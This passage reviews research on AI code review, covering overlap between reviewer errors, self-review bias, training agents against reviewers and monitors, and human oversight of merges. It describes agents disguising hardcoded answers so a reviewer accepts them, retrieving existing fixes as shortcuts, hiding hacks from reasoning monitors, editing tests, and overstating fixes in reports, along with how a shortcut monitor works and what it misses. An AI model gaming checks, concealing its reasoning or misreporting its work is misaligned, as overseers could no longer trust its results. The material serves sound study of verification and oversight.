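Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the faults in a project. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same faults, both will miss 30%, and the second check adds nothing. Between these two cases, the result depends on how strongly their misses are correlated:

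```text
share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

m = share of faults that each checker misses
r = correlation between their misses (0 = unrelated, 1 = identical)
```

With m at 30% and r at 0.5, both checkers would miss 19.5% of the faults.

### How much two reviewers overlap

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 Korean-language files written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In a fresh session, the same model found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together they found 85 and missed 65, or 43%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54, or 36%. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.3, which is closer to 0 (unrelated) than to 1 (identical).

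Two Claude reviews together found only 64 errors. The mixed pair found 21 extra errors, but that may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the Python code alone, Claude's reviews of its own code had a higher F1 score (40.7%) than GPT-5.4's best (37.2%).

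The experiment has several weaknesses. Claude inserted the errors on request rather than making them naturally. The scoring program could credit a finding just for pointing to the right line, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It also compared keywords with a Korean answer key, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.

Models from different companies may also make less independent errors as they improve. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and others (not the FrogNano team) of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

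### When Claude and Codex review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and the reviewer read the problem and the solution without running any code. The reviewer then had to submit a final program, either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

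| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Codex | Reviewed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Codex failed 33 problems without a review. It fixed 21 of them when it reviewed its own solutions. Claude fixed 26 when it reviewed them, though in at least one case it only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program. Claude failed ten problems without a review, and each reviewer fixed three of those. Codex was therefore no better than Claude at repairing Claude's failures, although ten is a small sample.

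The reviewers differed more in how often they broke working code. Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct solutions, while Claude broke three. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests. A reviewer that only posts comments would do less damage, because the writer could ignore bad advice.

Claude was a much stronger coder than Codex, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a better one. The results give a team more reason to choose the stronger model as reviewer than to choose a different one. Reviewing Codex's solutions also cost about twice as much with Claude as with Codex ($0.25 per problem against $0.12).

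### Models reviewing their own vulnerable code

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked five models to review programs that they had written themselves and that contained security vulnerabilities. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks. The researchers' analysis tool found the vulnerabilities with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. A typical fault in C looks like this:

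```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This line reserves memory for `n` four-byte integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the program reserves 4 bytes instead of more than 4 billion, then writes far past the end of the reserved memory.

The models recognised 70 of their own 89 vulnerable programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18 and Mistral Large all 17. Instructions to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models could evidently detect many of these faults in review but didn't avoid them when writing code.

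The 78.7% is probably higher than an ordinary review would achieve, because the prompt asked specifically about security vulnerabilities. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Each model reviewed only its own programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether another model would have caught the 19 that were missed.

Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable in a larger test of seven models. The gap between the two figures means little, because the first is a share of faults recognised and the second is a share of programs. They also founded the company that makes the analysis tool. Some of the tool's proofs assume 32-bit arithmetic, so the line above may be safe on a 64-bit system.

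### Reviewing in the same conversation

A model can also judge its own patch differently depending on where it sees it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. The model rated its patch in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation that presented the patch as text from a user.

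The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the benchmark's tests from patches that failed. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. It was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. It fell mainly because failing patches got higher ratings.

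Telling the model that it had written a patch made little difference. The bias was much weaker when the patch in the earlier reply came from another model. A team that tests a self-reviewing agent on other models' patches could therefore overestimate how well the agent will judge its own. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed the benchmark's tests, so their score of 0.99 doesn't show how well a review in a new conversation catches wrong patches that pass those tests. Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on such patches, and even the best setting accepted 45% of them.

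Song found a smaller effect. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the file, which was not a significant difference. These two reviews also differed in whether Claude could see the original request. The contrast with Khullar's result may be partly due to the tasks, because Song asked for a list of errors, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which is easier to inflate. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new session. Starting a new session for the review takes little effort, so it is a sensible precaution even though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

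### Preference for a model's own style

A reviewer could also favour its own model's code over someone else's. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this by showing models two solutions to the same short Python problem and asking which was better, without saying who had written them. For two models, X and Y, they had each model judge the same pairs:

```text
combined self-preference = share of pairs where X picks X's solution
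                           − share of pairs where Y picks X's solution
```

If model X picks its own solution in 70% of pairs and model Y picks X's in 55%, the combined self-preference is 15 percentage points. If both models pick X's solution in 70% of pairs, it is zero, because they agree about which code is better.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own solutions. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments, descriptions and type labels from the code and gave its local variables neutral names. These edits didn't change the share of solutions that passed their tests, so Claude Haiku had probably been responding to style.

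Models were also poor at recognising their own code. When shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. When asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to pick the longer one.

These results come from short, standalone problems and mostly from small or fast models, so they may not apply to pull requests. Outside code, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) similarly reports little or no bias when models are asked to accept corrections that a computer can check.

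### Pull requests that AI both writes and reviews

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) give the largest count for real pull requests in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, including 166,442 in which Copilot reviewed its own pull requests. A different product reviewed the change in 45,269 cases. These counts overlap because 4,773 pull requests had both kinds of review. The real totals are higher, because the researchers counted only pull requests and reviews with a recognisable trace of the product in their text or account name.

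They then compared how many comments four products left on their own pull requests and on those of other products:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own product | Comments per pull request, other products | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 | 0.27 |

Three of the four products left more comments on their own code, whereas a product that went easy on its own code would probably leave fewer. This isn't evidence that they are harsher on it. A minority of pull requests with very many comments pushed up the averages, and all four effect sizes are small on a scale from 0, where the two groups overlap completely, to 1, where every pull request in one group has more comments than every one in the other.

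The two groups of pull requests also differ in ways the study did not adjust for, such as size, programming language and project. These differences can affect comments even when the reviewer stays the same. For example, CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's.

The groups also don't show which model did the reviewing. Two products can run the same model, and one product can run several, so in some of the cross-product reviews a model may be reviewing its own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also have no record of which pull requests contained bugs, so a reviewer that left more comments could have caught more problems or raised more false alarms. A proper test of bias would give the same changes, with known bugs in them, to reviewers whose models are known.

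### OpenAI's comparison of agent-written and human-written code

One of these problems doesn't arise in OpenAI's data, because Codex's writer and reviewer are known to be the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

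OpenAI also tested the reviewer with less computation for each review, using problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The share also fell faster for Codex-written code as computation was reduced.

A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but so would bugs in Codex's code that are harder for any reviewer to find. Having an unrelated model review both sets would help separate the two explanations. The test also leaves out what would be the worst kind of blind spot, a bug that Codex's writer and both generations of reviewer miss.

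Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

### What training against a reviewer does

A reviewer can also score an agent's attempts during training, so that the agent earns a reward only if its patch passes the tests and the reviewer accepts it. Suppose an agent makes many attempts at `parse_duration`. Some produce patch A, and some produce patch C, which the reviewer rejects. In a few attempts, the agent names patch C's table of answers `COMMON_DURATIONS` and adds a comment that it speeds up frequent requests, and the reviewer accepts the patch.

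Training makes the open version of C less likely and the disguised version more likely. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the reviewer accepts.

This can make a reviewer look better than it is. Suppose that before training, 90 of every 100 gamed patches are open and 10 are disguised, and the reviewer catches only the open ones, so its measured catch rate is 90%. If training eliminates the open ones and leaves the disguised ones, the reviewer will catch none of the gamed patches that remain. A developer who measured the catch rate only before training would still believe it was 90%.

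A separate reviewer that played no part in training would be a better check, as long as it didn't share the first reviewer's weaknesses.

### Why OpenAI separates the two jobs

Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers should not use the same reviewer for training and for pull requests. In training, developers want a verifier (any check that decides whether the agent's work is good enough) to catch as many mistakes as possible, and can accept many false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to work from incomplete instructions, and people will stop using it if it raises too many false alarms.

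OpenAI warns that using one verifier both to train coding agents and to review code for people could make it fail at both. An agent trained on rewards from a very sensitive reviewer might write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate its users. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task, designed for the way people work, and monitors how well it grades Codex's code.

False alarms also do harm in training. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, points out that rejecting correct work penalises correct behaviour. How much this matters depends on which correct patches the verifier rejects.

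Suppose an agent writes eight patches for a task, four of them correct, and the verifier accepts only two, both correct. The method in *FrogNano* would give each accepted patch a score of about 1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. The four correct patches would still average about 0.6, compared with −0.6 for the wrong ones. If the verifier rejects correct patches at random, then over many tasks training will still favour correct code, though more slowly.

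If a verifier always rejects the same kind of correct patch, the agent will learn to avoid that kind. For example, a verifier that rejected every patch without extra error handling would teach the agent to add needless fallbacks, which are a code smell. So OpenAI's tolerance for false alarms in training is reasonable only if the false alarms don't follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

### The Qwen team's behaviour monitor

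The Qwen team used a monitor during training to penalise shortcuts, many of which its tests could not detect. Its review of an earlier model's runs had found that retrieving an existing solution was the shortcut most strongly associated with passing. The Qwen team describes the monitor in four steps:

1. It records each trajectory, including the commands, network requests, Git operations (reads and changes of the project's history), opened and edited files, and final patch.
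2. It compares the trajectory with a set of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the kind of leak it could indicate, and how to respond. Examples include searching for the original pull request and looking up the identifier of the commit that fixed the issue.
3. If a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty lowers its reward.
4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new trajectories, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring shortcut to the pattern set and uses the updated set in the next stretch.

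The fourth step is there because an improving agent can discover shortcuts that nobody had thought to list. The team then compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. A "clean" success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a "flagged" success passes but triggers it:

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Flagged, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Flagged, with monitor |
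|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 41.35% | 64.98% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 23.76% | 66.33% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 20.61% | 50.27% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 28.57% | 60.53% | 0.56% |

On average, flagged successes almost disappeared and clean successes rose by about 20 percentage points, but the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though more than 40% of its successes were flagged.

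The monitor's verdicts also determine which runs count as clean, so any hack it misses counts as a clean success. The team's example patterns all involve finding an existing fix, and patch C would match none of them. Training rewards the agent for avoiding the listed patterns, so unlisted hacks are a greater concern after training than before. If 5% of all the monitored model's runs had passed by using hacks that the monitor missed, the true clean rate would be 55.5% instead of 60.5%.

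The monitor could also flag honest runs. An agent might trigger it by opening a GitHub page to read a library's documentation, yet still solve the task honestly. The table would count that run as flagged. Some of the rise in clean successes could therefore come from the model learning to avoid harmless behaviour that the monitor had flagged. To measure the real improvement, the team would need people, or a monitor not used in training, to check a sample of both clean and flagged runs.

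### Penalties and concealment

The Qwen team's list of recorded evidence contains actions and code, but not the model's written reasoning. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch hacks that the code doesn't reveal. But in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising a model for suspect reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to hack.

This happens because the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hacking or by no longer writing about the hack. If hacking still helps it pass the tests, it can keep the reward by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. The reasoning then looks more honest while the code gets no better, and developers lose useful evidence of hacking.

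Later work suggests that models can hide hacks even when their reasoning isn't penalised, as two of the small models trained by Hu and colleagues did. Developers still have reason not to penalise reasoning they want to use as evidence, but this doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be honest.

Penalising actions has a similar weakness, because the agent can look for another way to get the same result. For example, an agent that loses reward for opening the original pull request might find the same fix in a later release of the software. Actions are still harder to hide than reasoning, since downloading a file leaves a record whether or not the agent mentions it.

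### Judges that reward longer code

The Qwen team also found that agents exploited reviewers that judged code without using the finished program. In one set of tasks, agents built web pages and a static judge scored the source code and screenshots. During training, the agents wrote longer and longer code because it scored higher. Agent-written code is often verbose already, and a judge like this would encourage agents to make it longer.

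The team then built a judge that uses the page. One model reads the request and plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and another model scores the recording together with the source code. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the agents scored higher on test tasks than with either static judge.

This judge can still miss bugs because it plans all its actions before it starts. If it doesn't plan to test the "back" button, an agent isn't penalized for leaving that button broken.

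### Rebuilding verifiers as models improve

For larger tasks, in which agents built whole projects from a written description, the Qwen team used another agent as the judge. Early versions of this judge often read the code without running it. Some fixed bugs in the project before scoring it, relied on the project's own tests, or excused failed tests.

The team revised the judge's instructions several times and tested each version on 104 tasks with up to four competing projects each. The judge chose the project that did best on the original software's tests 57.9% of the time with the first revision and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered this to 59.6%. The average gap in test score between the judge's choice and the best project was almost the same for the first and fourth revisions (0.086 and 0.089), so the judge made fewer wrong choices with the fourth,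 but those choices scored further below the best project on average.

From cases like these, the Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Its experience with the behaviour monitor partly supports this, because removing later commits from the repositories before training had not stopped agents from finding solutions elsewhere. But the main experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, not with one that never changed, so it does not show how much the updates contributed.

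*FrogNano* offers a partial counterexample, because its small agent rarely attempted hacks at any stage of its training against hidden tests.

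## Who decides to merge

Training shapes the patches that agents submit, but each project decides how much an automated reviewer's verdict counts. The reviewer can advise a person, block merges, approve routine changes while people approve risky ones, or decide alone.

### Four arrangements

When an AI reviewer acts only as an adviser, it posts findings and a person decides whether to merge each change. In Kamalı and colleagues' proposed workflow, an agent first checks a draft pull request for syntax errors and violations of project policy. The author can question the findings, revise the draft and ask for another round before a human reviewer reads it. A wrong patch still gets through if the person approves it, even if the AI reviewer warned about it. False alarms waste the time of whoever reads the comments.

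A reviewer used as a merge gate blocks any change in which it reports a serious problem. People can't overlook a correct warning, but a false alarm holds up a correct patch until somebody overrides the gate or changes the code. If the author is an agent, it may keep revising correct code until the reviewer approves it, for example by adding a needless fallback that people then have to maintain.

A project can also require a person's approval only for risky changes, such as those that affect logins or payments, and merge the rest automatically if they pass its checks. A wrong patch then gets through if the project classes it as routine and the AI reviewer misses the fault. If no person approves any changes, every wrong patch the AI reviewer accepts reaches users. An agent can respond to a false alarm by trying again, but nobody is there to notice that the reviewer was mistaken.

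A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. It assumes 1,000 passing patches, 167 of them wrong. At the error rates from Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5.5 at high effort would accept 76 of the wrong patches and reject 48 correct ones. The calculation also uses the invented assumptions that a person catches half of the wrong patches they read, recognises every correct one, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's.

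| Arrangement | Patches a person reads | Wrong patches merged | Correct patches held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 1,000 | 38 to 84 | 0 |
| Merge gate, then a person | 861 | 38 | 48 |
| Merge gate, with a person for risky changes | 200 | 57 | 48 |
| Merge gate, no person | 0 | 76 | 48 |

The adviser's result ranges from 38, if the person acts on every correct warning, to 84, if they ignore them all. The third row assumes that the 200 risky patches include half of the wrong ones the reviewer accepted. Adding a person to the merge gate achieves nothing if they approve everything without reading it, and 76 wrong patches then get through.

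### The case for ending human inspection

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop inspecting ordinary changes. He lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge within the team, and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. He thinks agents can now serve all four more cheaply than people. An agent can read the full files, tests and history as well as the diff, fix a problem and rerun the tests, and write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, and earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logical errors.

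Monperrus also thinks it is a dead end to have agents write code and people review all of it. Agents produce plausible code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows, reviewers hurry, and approval becomes a formality. The team loses much of the speed of AI without the protection of a real review. He would have an independent agent approve each change, backed by test coverage, security scans and a record of its reasoning. People would approve only high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

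The paper presents no new experiment, and some of its evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. It relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, but stronger tests reject some of the patches counted in such scores. Monperrus calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Opus 5 took almost ten minutes per review on CRBugBench, and Claude's results varied widely across three reviews of the same files in Song's experiment. Monperrus supports his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a paper from 2015, long before coding agents submitted pull requests.

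### What the two sides disagree about

Because agents missed bugs on CRBugBench, especially in private code, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents aren't ready to review without people. They would let agents merge changes alone only if the changes are narrow and could do little harm. For consequential changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. They expect this boundary to move as models improve, and advise teams to test reviewers on bugs from their own repositories.

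Both sides would therefore leave the riskiest changes to people and trivial ones to agents, but they disagree about everything in between. Monperrus counts most new features, bug fixes and refactoring as routine, whereas agents in CRBugBench were worse at reviewing bug fixes than new features.

One disagreement is about correlated errors, where a model reviewing code overlooks the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Monperrus accepts that this may happen and suggests requiring several agents, ideally based on different models, to agree before a merge. Yang and colleagues tried a related approach, in which an agent combined the findings of three reviews. With three different models, it found 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 52.8% of those they had missed. With three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 68.0% and 53.6%, so mixing models didn't help here. Requiring agreement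 also blocks more correct patches. If three reviewers each reject 6% of correct patches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 17%.

The two sides also disagree about project context. Monperrus considers the objection that only people can tell whether a change fits the system's design, for instance whether it duplicates existing code. He replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to enforce this. That may be true of large decisions, but few design documents would mention a helper as small as `split_units`, so whoever reviews the change would have to catch patch B's duplication.

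Monperrus acknowledges that legal frameworks for accountability assume a named human decision-maker. He proposes that agents pass uncertain or high-risk changes to a person, and that ethical questions be handled when requirements are set and after release. But an agent that is confidently wrong about a change won't pass it on. Every model in CRBugBench, for example, approved the faulty Selenium change. Monperrus also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection.

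A named person adds little protection if they approve changes without reading them, so much of the dispute depends on how well people review.

### How people cope with agents' output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers also compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, and got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times.

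Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

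The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Monperrus could reasonably argue that the human reviews the company lost weren't preventing much harm, but He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't suddenly drop. The revert rate misses unnoticed defects and code that is harder to maintain. Nobody would revert patch B, for example, because it works. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on developers' use of commercial AI tools.

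The evidence from public projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. In its data, agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

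*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with a trace, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. It fell only to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. The fleet operators' rate had been about 50% even in early 2024, before agents were in use.

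Studies also disagree on whether agents' pull requests draw more comments than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments but merged faster, while Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work. Review bots can distort these counts. They wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

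Agarwal and colleagues also looked for causes of these trends in articles and Reddit threads about code review, sampling 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of cause and effect. Practitioners commonly said that a heavier workload makes reviewers skim, and that tidy, conventional code makes them less wary, which would fit the mostly calm comments that Huang and colleagues found on agents' pull requests. Reviewers who distrust AI's code read it more carefully but more slowly. Reviewers who skim a change and never understand it are also less able to review the next one.

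Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review improves code quality. They also reported that requiring human approval for every change adds delay, and that requiring it only for important changes can reduce that delay. These are opinions, many from early adopters and vendors, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as evidence about typical teams.

### What people do with an AI review

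An AI review may not make a human reviewer more thorough. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing 48 faults that the researchers had inserted, from duplicated code to logic errors. Each developer started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a review that listed every inserted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

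| Starting point | Issues reported, on average | Inserted faults found | Different lines commented on, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 50% (median) | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% (median) | 371 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | Usually 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted faults on average, so developers who started from them found few others. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, and the extra issues they reported were mostly less severe. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because developers had to check the comments against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have written their own.

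GPT-4 is much older than the models in current AI reviewers, and the programs had at most 528 lines. The results for the complete review suggest that people would report most of the faults a better AI reviewer found, but they might still not look for the ones it missed.

The industrial study *Automated Code Review In Practice*, from December 2024, examined how developers used an early AI reviewer in ordinary work. It covered 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 with automated reviews. Of the reviewer's comments, 73.8% were labelled "resolved", but most of the developers surveyed noticed only a minor improvement in code quality. Pull requests also took longer to close after the reviewer was introduced. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that an advisory reviewer will save people time, though newer reviewers might do better.

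### Making the agent's work easier to check

Another way to help reviewers is to have the agent hand over better evidence. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested written agreements that set out the task, what the agent may do, what it must hand back, and how the reviewer will judge the result. For `parse_duration`, the contract could be:

```text
Task:            convert any mix of hours, minutes and seconds to seconds
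May change:      durations.py; new test files
May not change:  existing tests; CI settings
Must hand back:  changed files with reasons; commands run; test results;
                 known limitations
Accept if:       all tests pass and the code reuses existing helpers
```

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on ten small tasks in a toy project over 64 runs. In thirty pairs of runs, one run got a contract and the other got a well-written ordinary request for the same task. Three instances of Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed each result without seeing the contract, for a total of 192 reviews.

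The contracts didn't make the code more correct, because all 64 runs passed the hidden checks. The average score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, with improvements in 22 pairs and a decline in none. The agents' reports changed a great deal:

| Included in the report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with a report template (four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
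| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agents used 13% more tokens and took 38% more time with the contracts. The higher scores are less surprising because the contracts called for the kind of evidence that the reviewers were scoring. Schmalbach concludes that agents provide this evidence when asked but seldom otherwise. The reviewers were models from the same family as the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would find more faults or work faster.

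A fuller report can also contain errors. One agent wrote that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't object. A project should therefore rerun the tests itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

Agents also need something honest to do when a test is wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority. Eight models tried nine *EvilGenie* problems whose tests contained errors or rejected valid answers. Some agents had the reporting tool, some had a written policy against hacking, and some had both. There were 360 runs for each arrangement:

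| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against hacking | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never hacked, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved did not change significantly. Agents filed 154 reports, 153 of which correctly identified the fault. Without such a tool, a developer might never hear about a faulty test. Across all 1,800 runs, agents raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in their submitted answers only 12% of the time.

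The tool's effect is uncertain because the prompts also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez counted every edit to a test file as a hack, including 70 runs across the four main arrangements in which the final solution was correct. Every problem in the runs with the tool had a faulty test, so the experiment can't show how often agents would report a sound test as faulty to avoid a difficult task. A person should therefore confirm each report before changing a test.

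### A merge procedure for patches A, B and C

A project could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Set the terms.** A maintainer gives the agent the contract above and a way to report faulty tests.
2. **Run protected tests.** The project restores the original tests and CI settings and runs them on the patch. It then runs new tests that someone wrote from the request after the agent had finished, such as "2h5m" and "12h". A failure blocks the merge, unless a person finds that the test is wrong. Any edit to existing tests or CI settings also needs a person's approval.
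3. **Run static analysis.** The agent gets the warnings and can fix them before anyone spends time on a review.
4. **Run the automated reviewer.** In a new session, it reads the request, the diff and the repository before it sees any test results. It can block the patch only by supplying a failing test that follows from the request. Its other findings are advice.
5. **Ask a person to decide.** They read the request and the diff, write down their own concerns, and only then open the automated review. A team could skip this step for narrow, low-risk changes, such as corrections to documentation.

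Patch C passes the three original tests but fails on "2h5m" in step 2. If the agent sees that input, it could add `"2h5m": 7500` to its table, so the project needs new inputs for each attempt.

Patch B passes steps 2 and 3. In step 4, the reviewer could report the duplicated helper and the dead branch. Neither finding blocks the patch, because B works. But the contract requires agents to reuse existing helpers, so the person has a clear reason to send it back. If the reviewer doesn't search for the existing helper and the person doesn't remember it, the project will merge the duplicate.

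Patch A passes every step, and the person merges it. The reviewer has to demonstrate a bug before it can block a patch, so false alarms mostly take the person some time to read. The drawback is that the person can ignore a correct warning if it comes without a test.

The procedure would also miss a special case that covers all the new test inputs. Nobody checks the agent's trajectory, so a fix copied from elsewhere would get through too. In a larger change, the person might approve code they haven't understood.

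Even patch A could have a bug that nobody has thought to test. Suppose `split_units` ignores a number with no unit after it. A user who types "1h30" would then get 3600 seconds instead of 5400, with no error message. The request doesn't mention this input, and the bug would be in a file the patch doesn't change.
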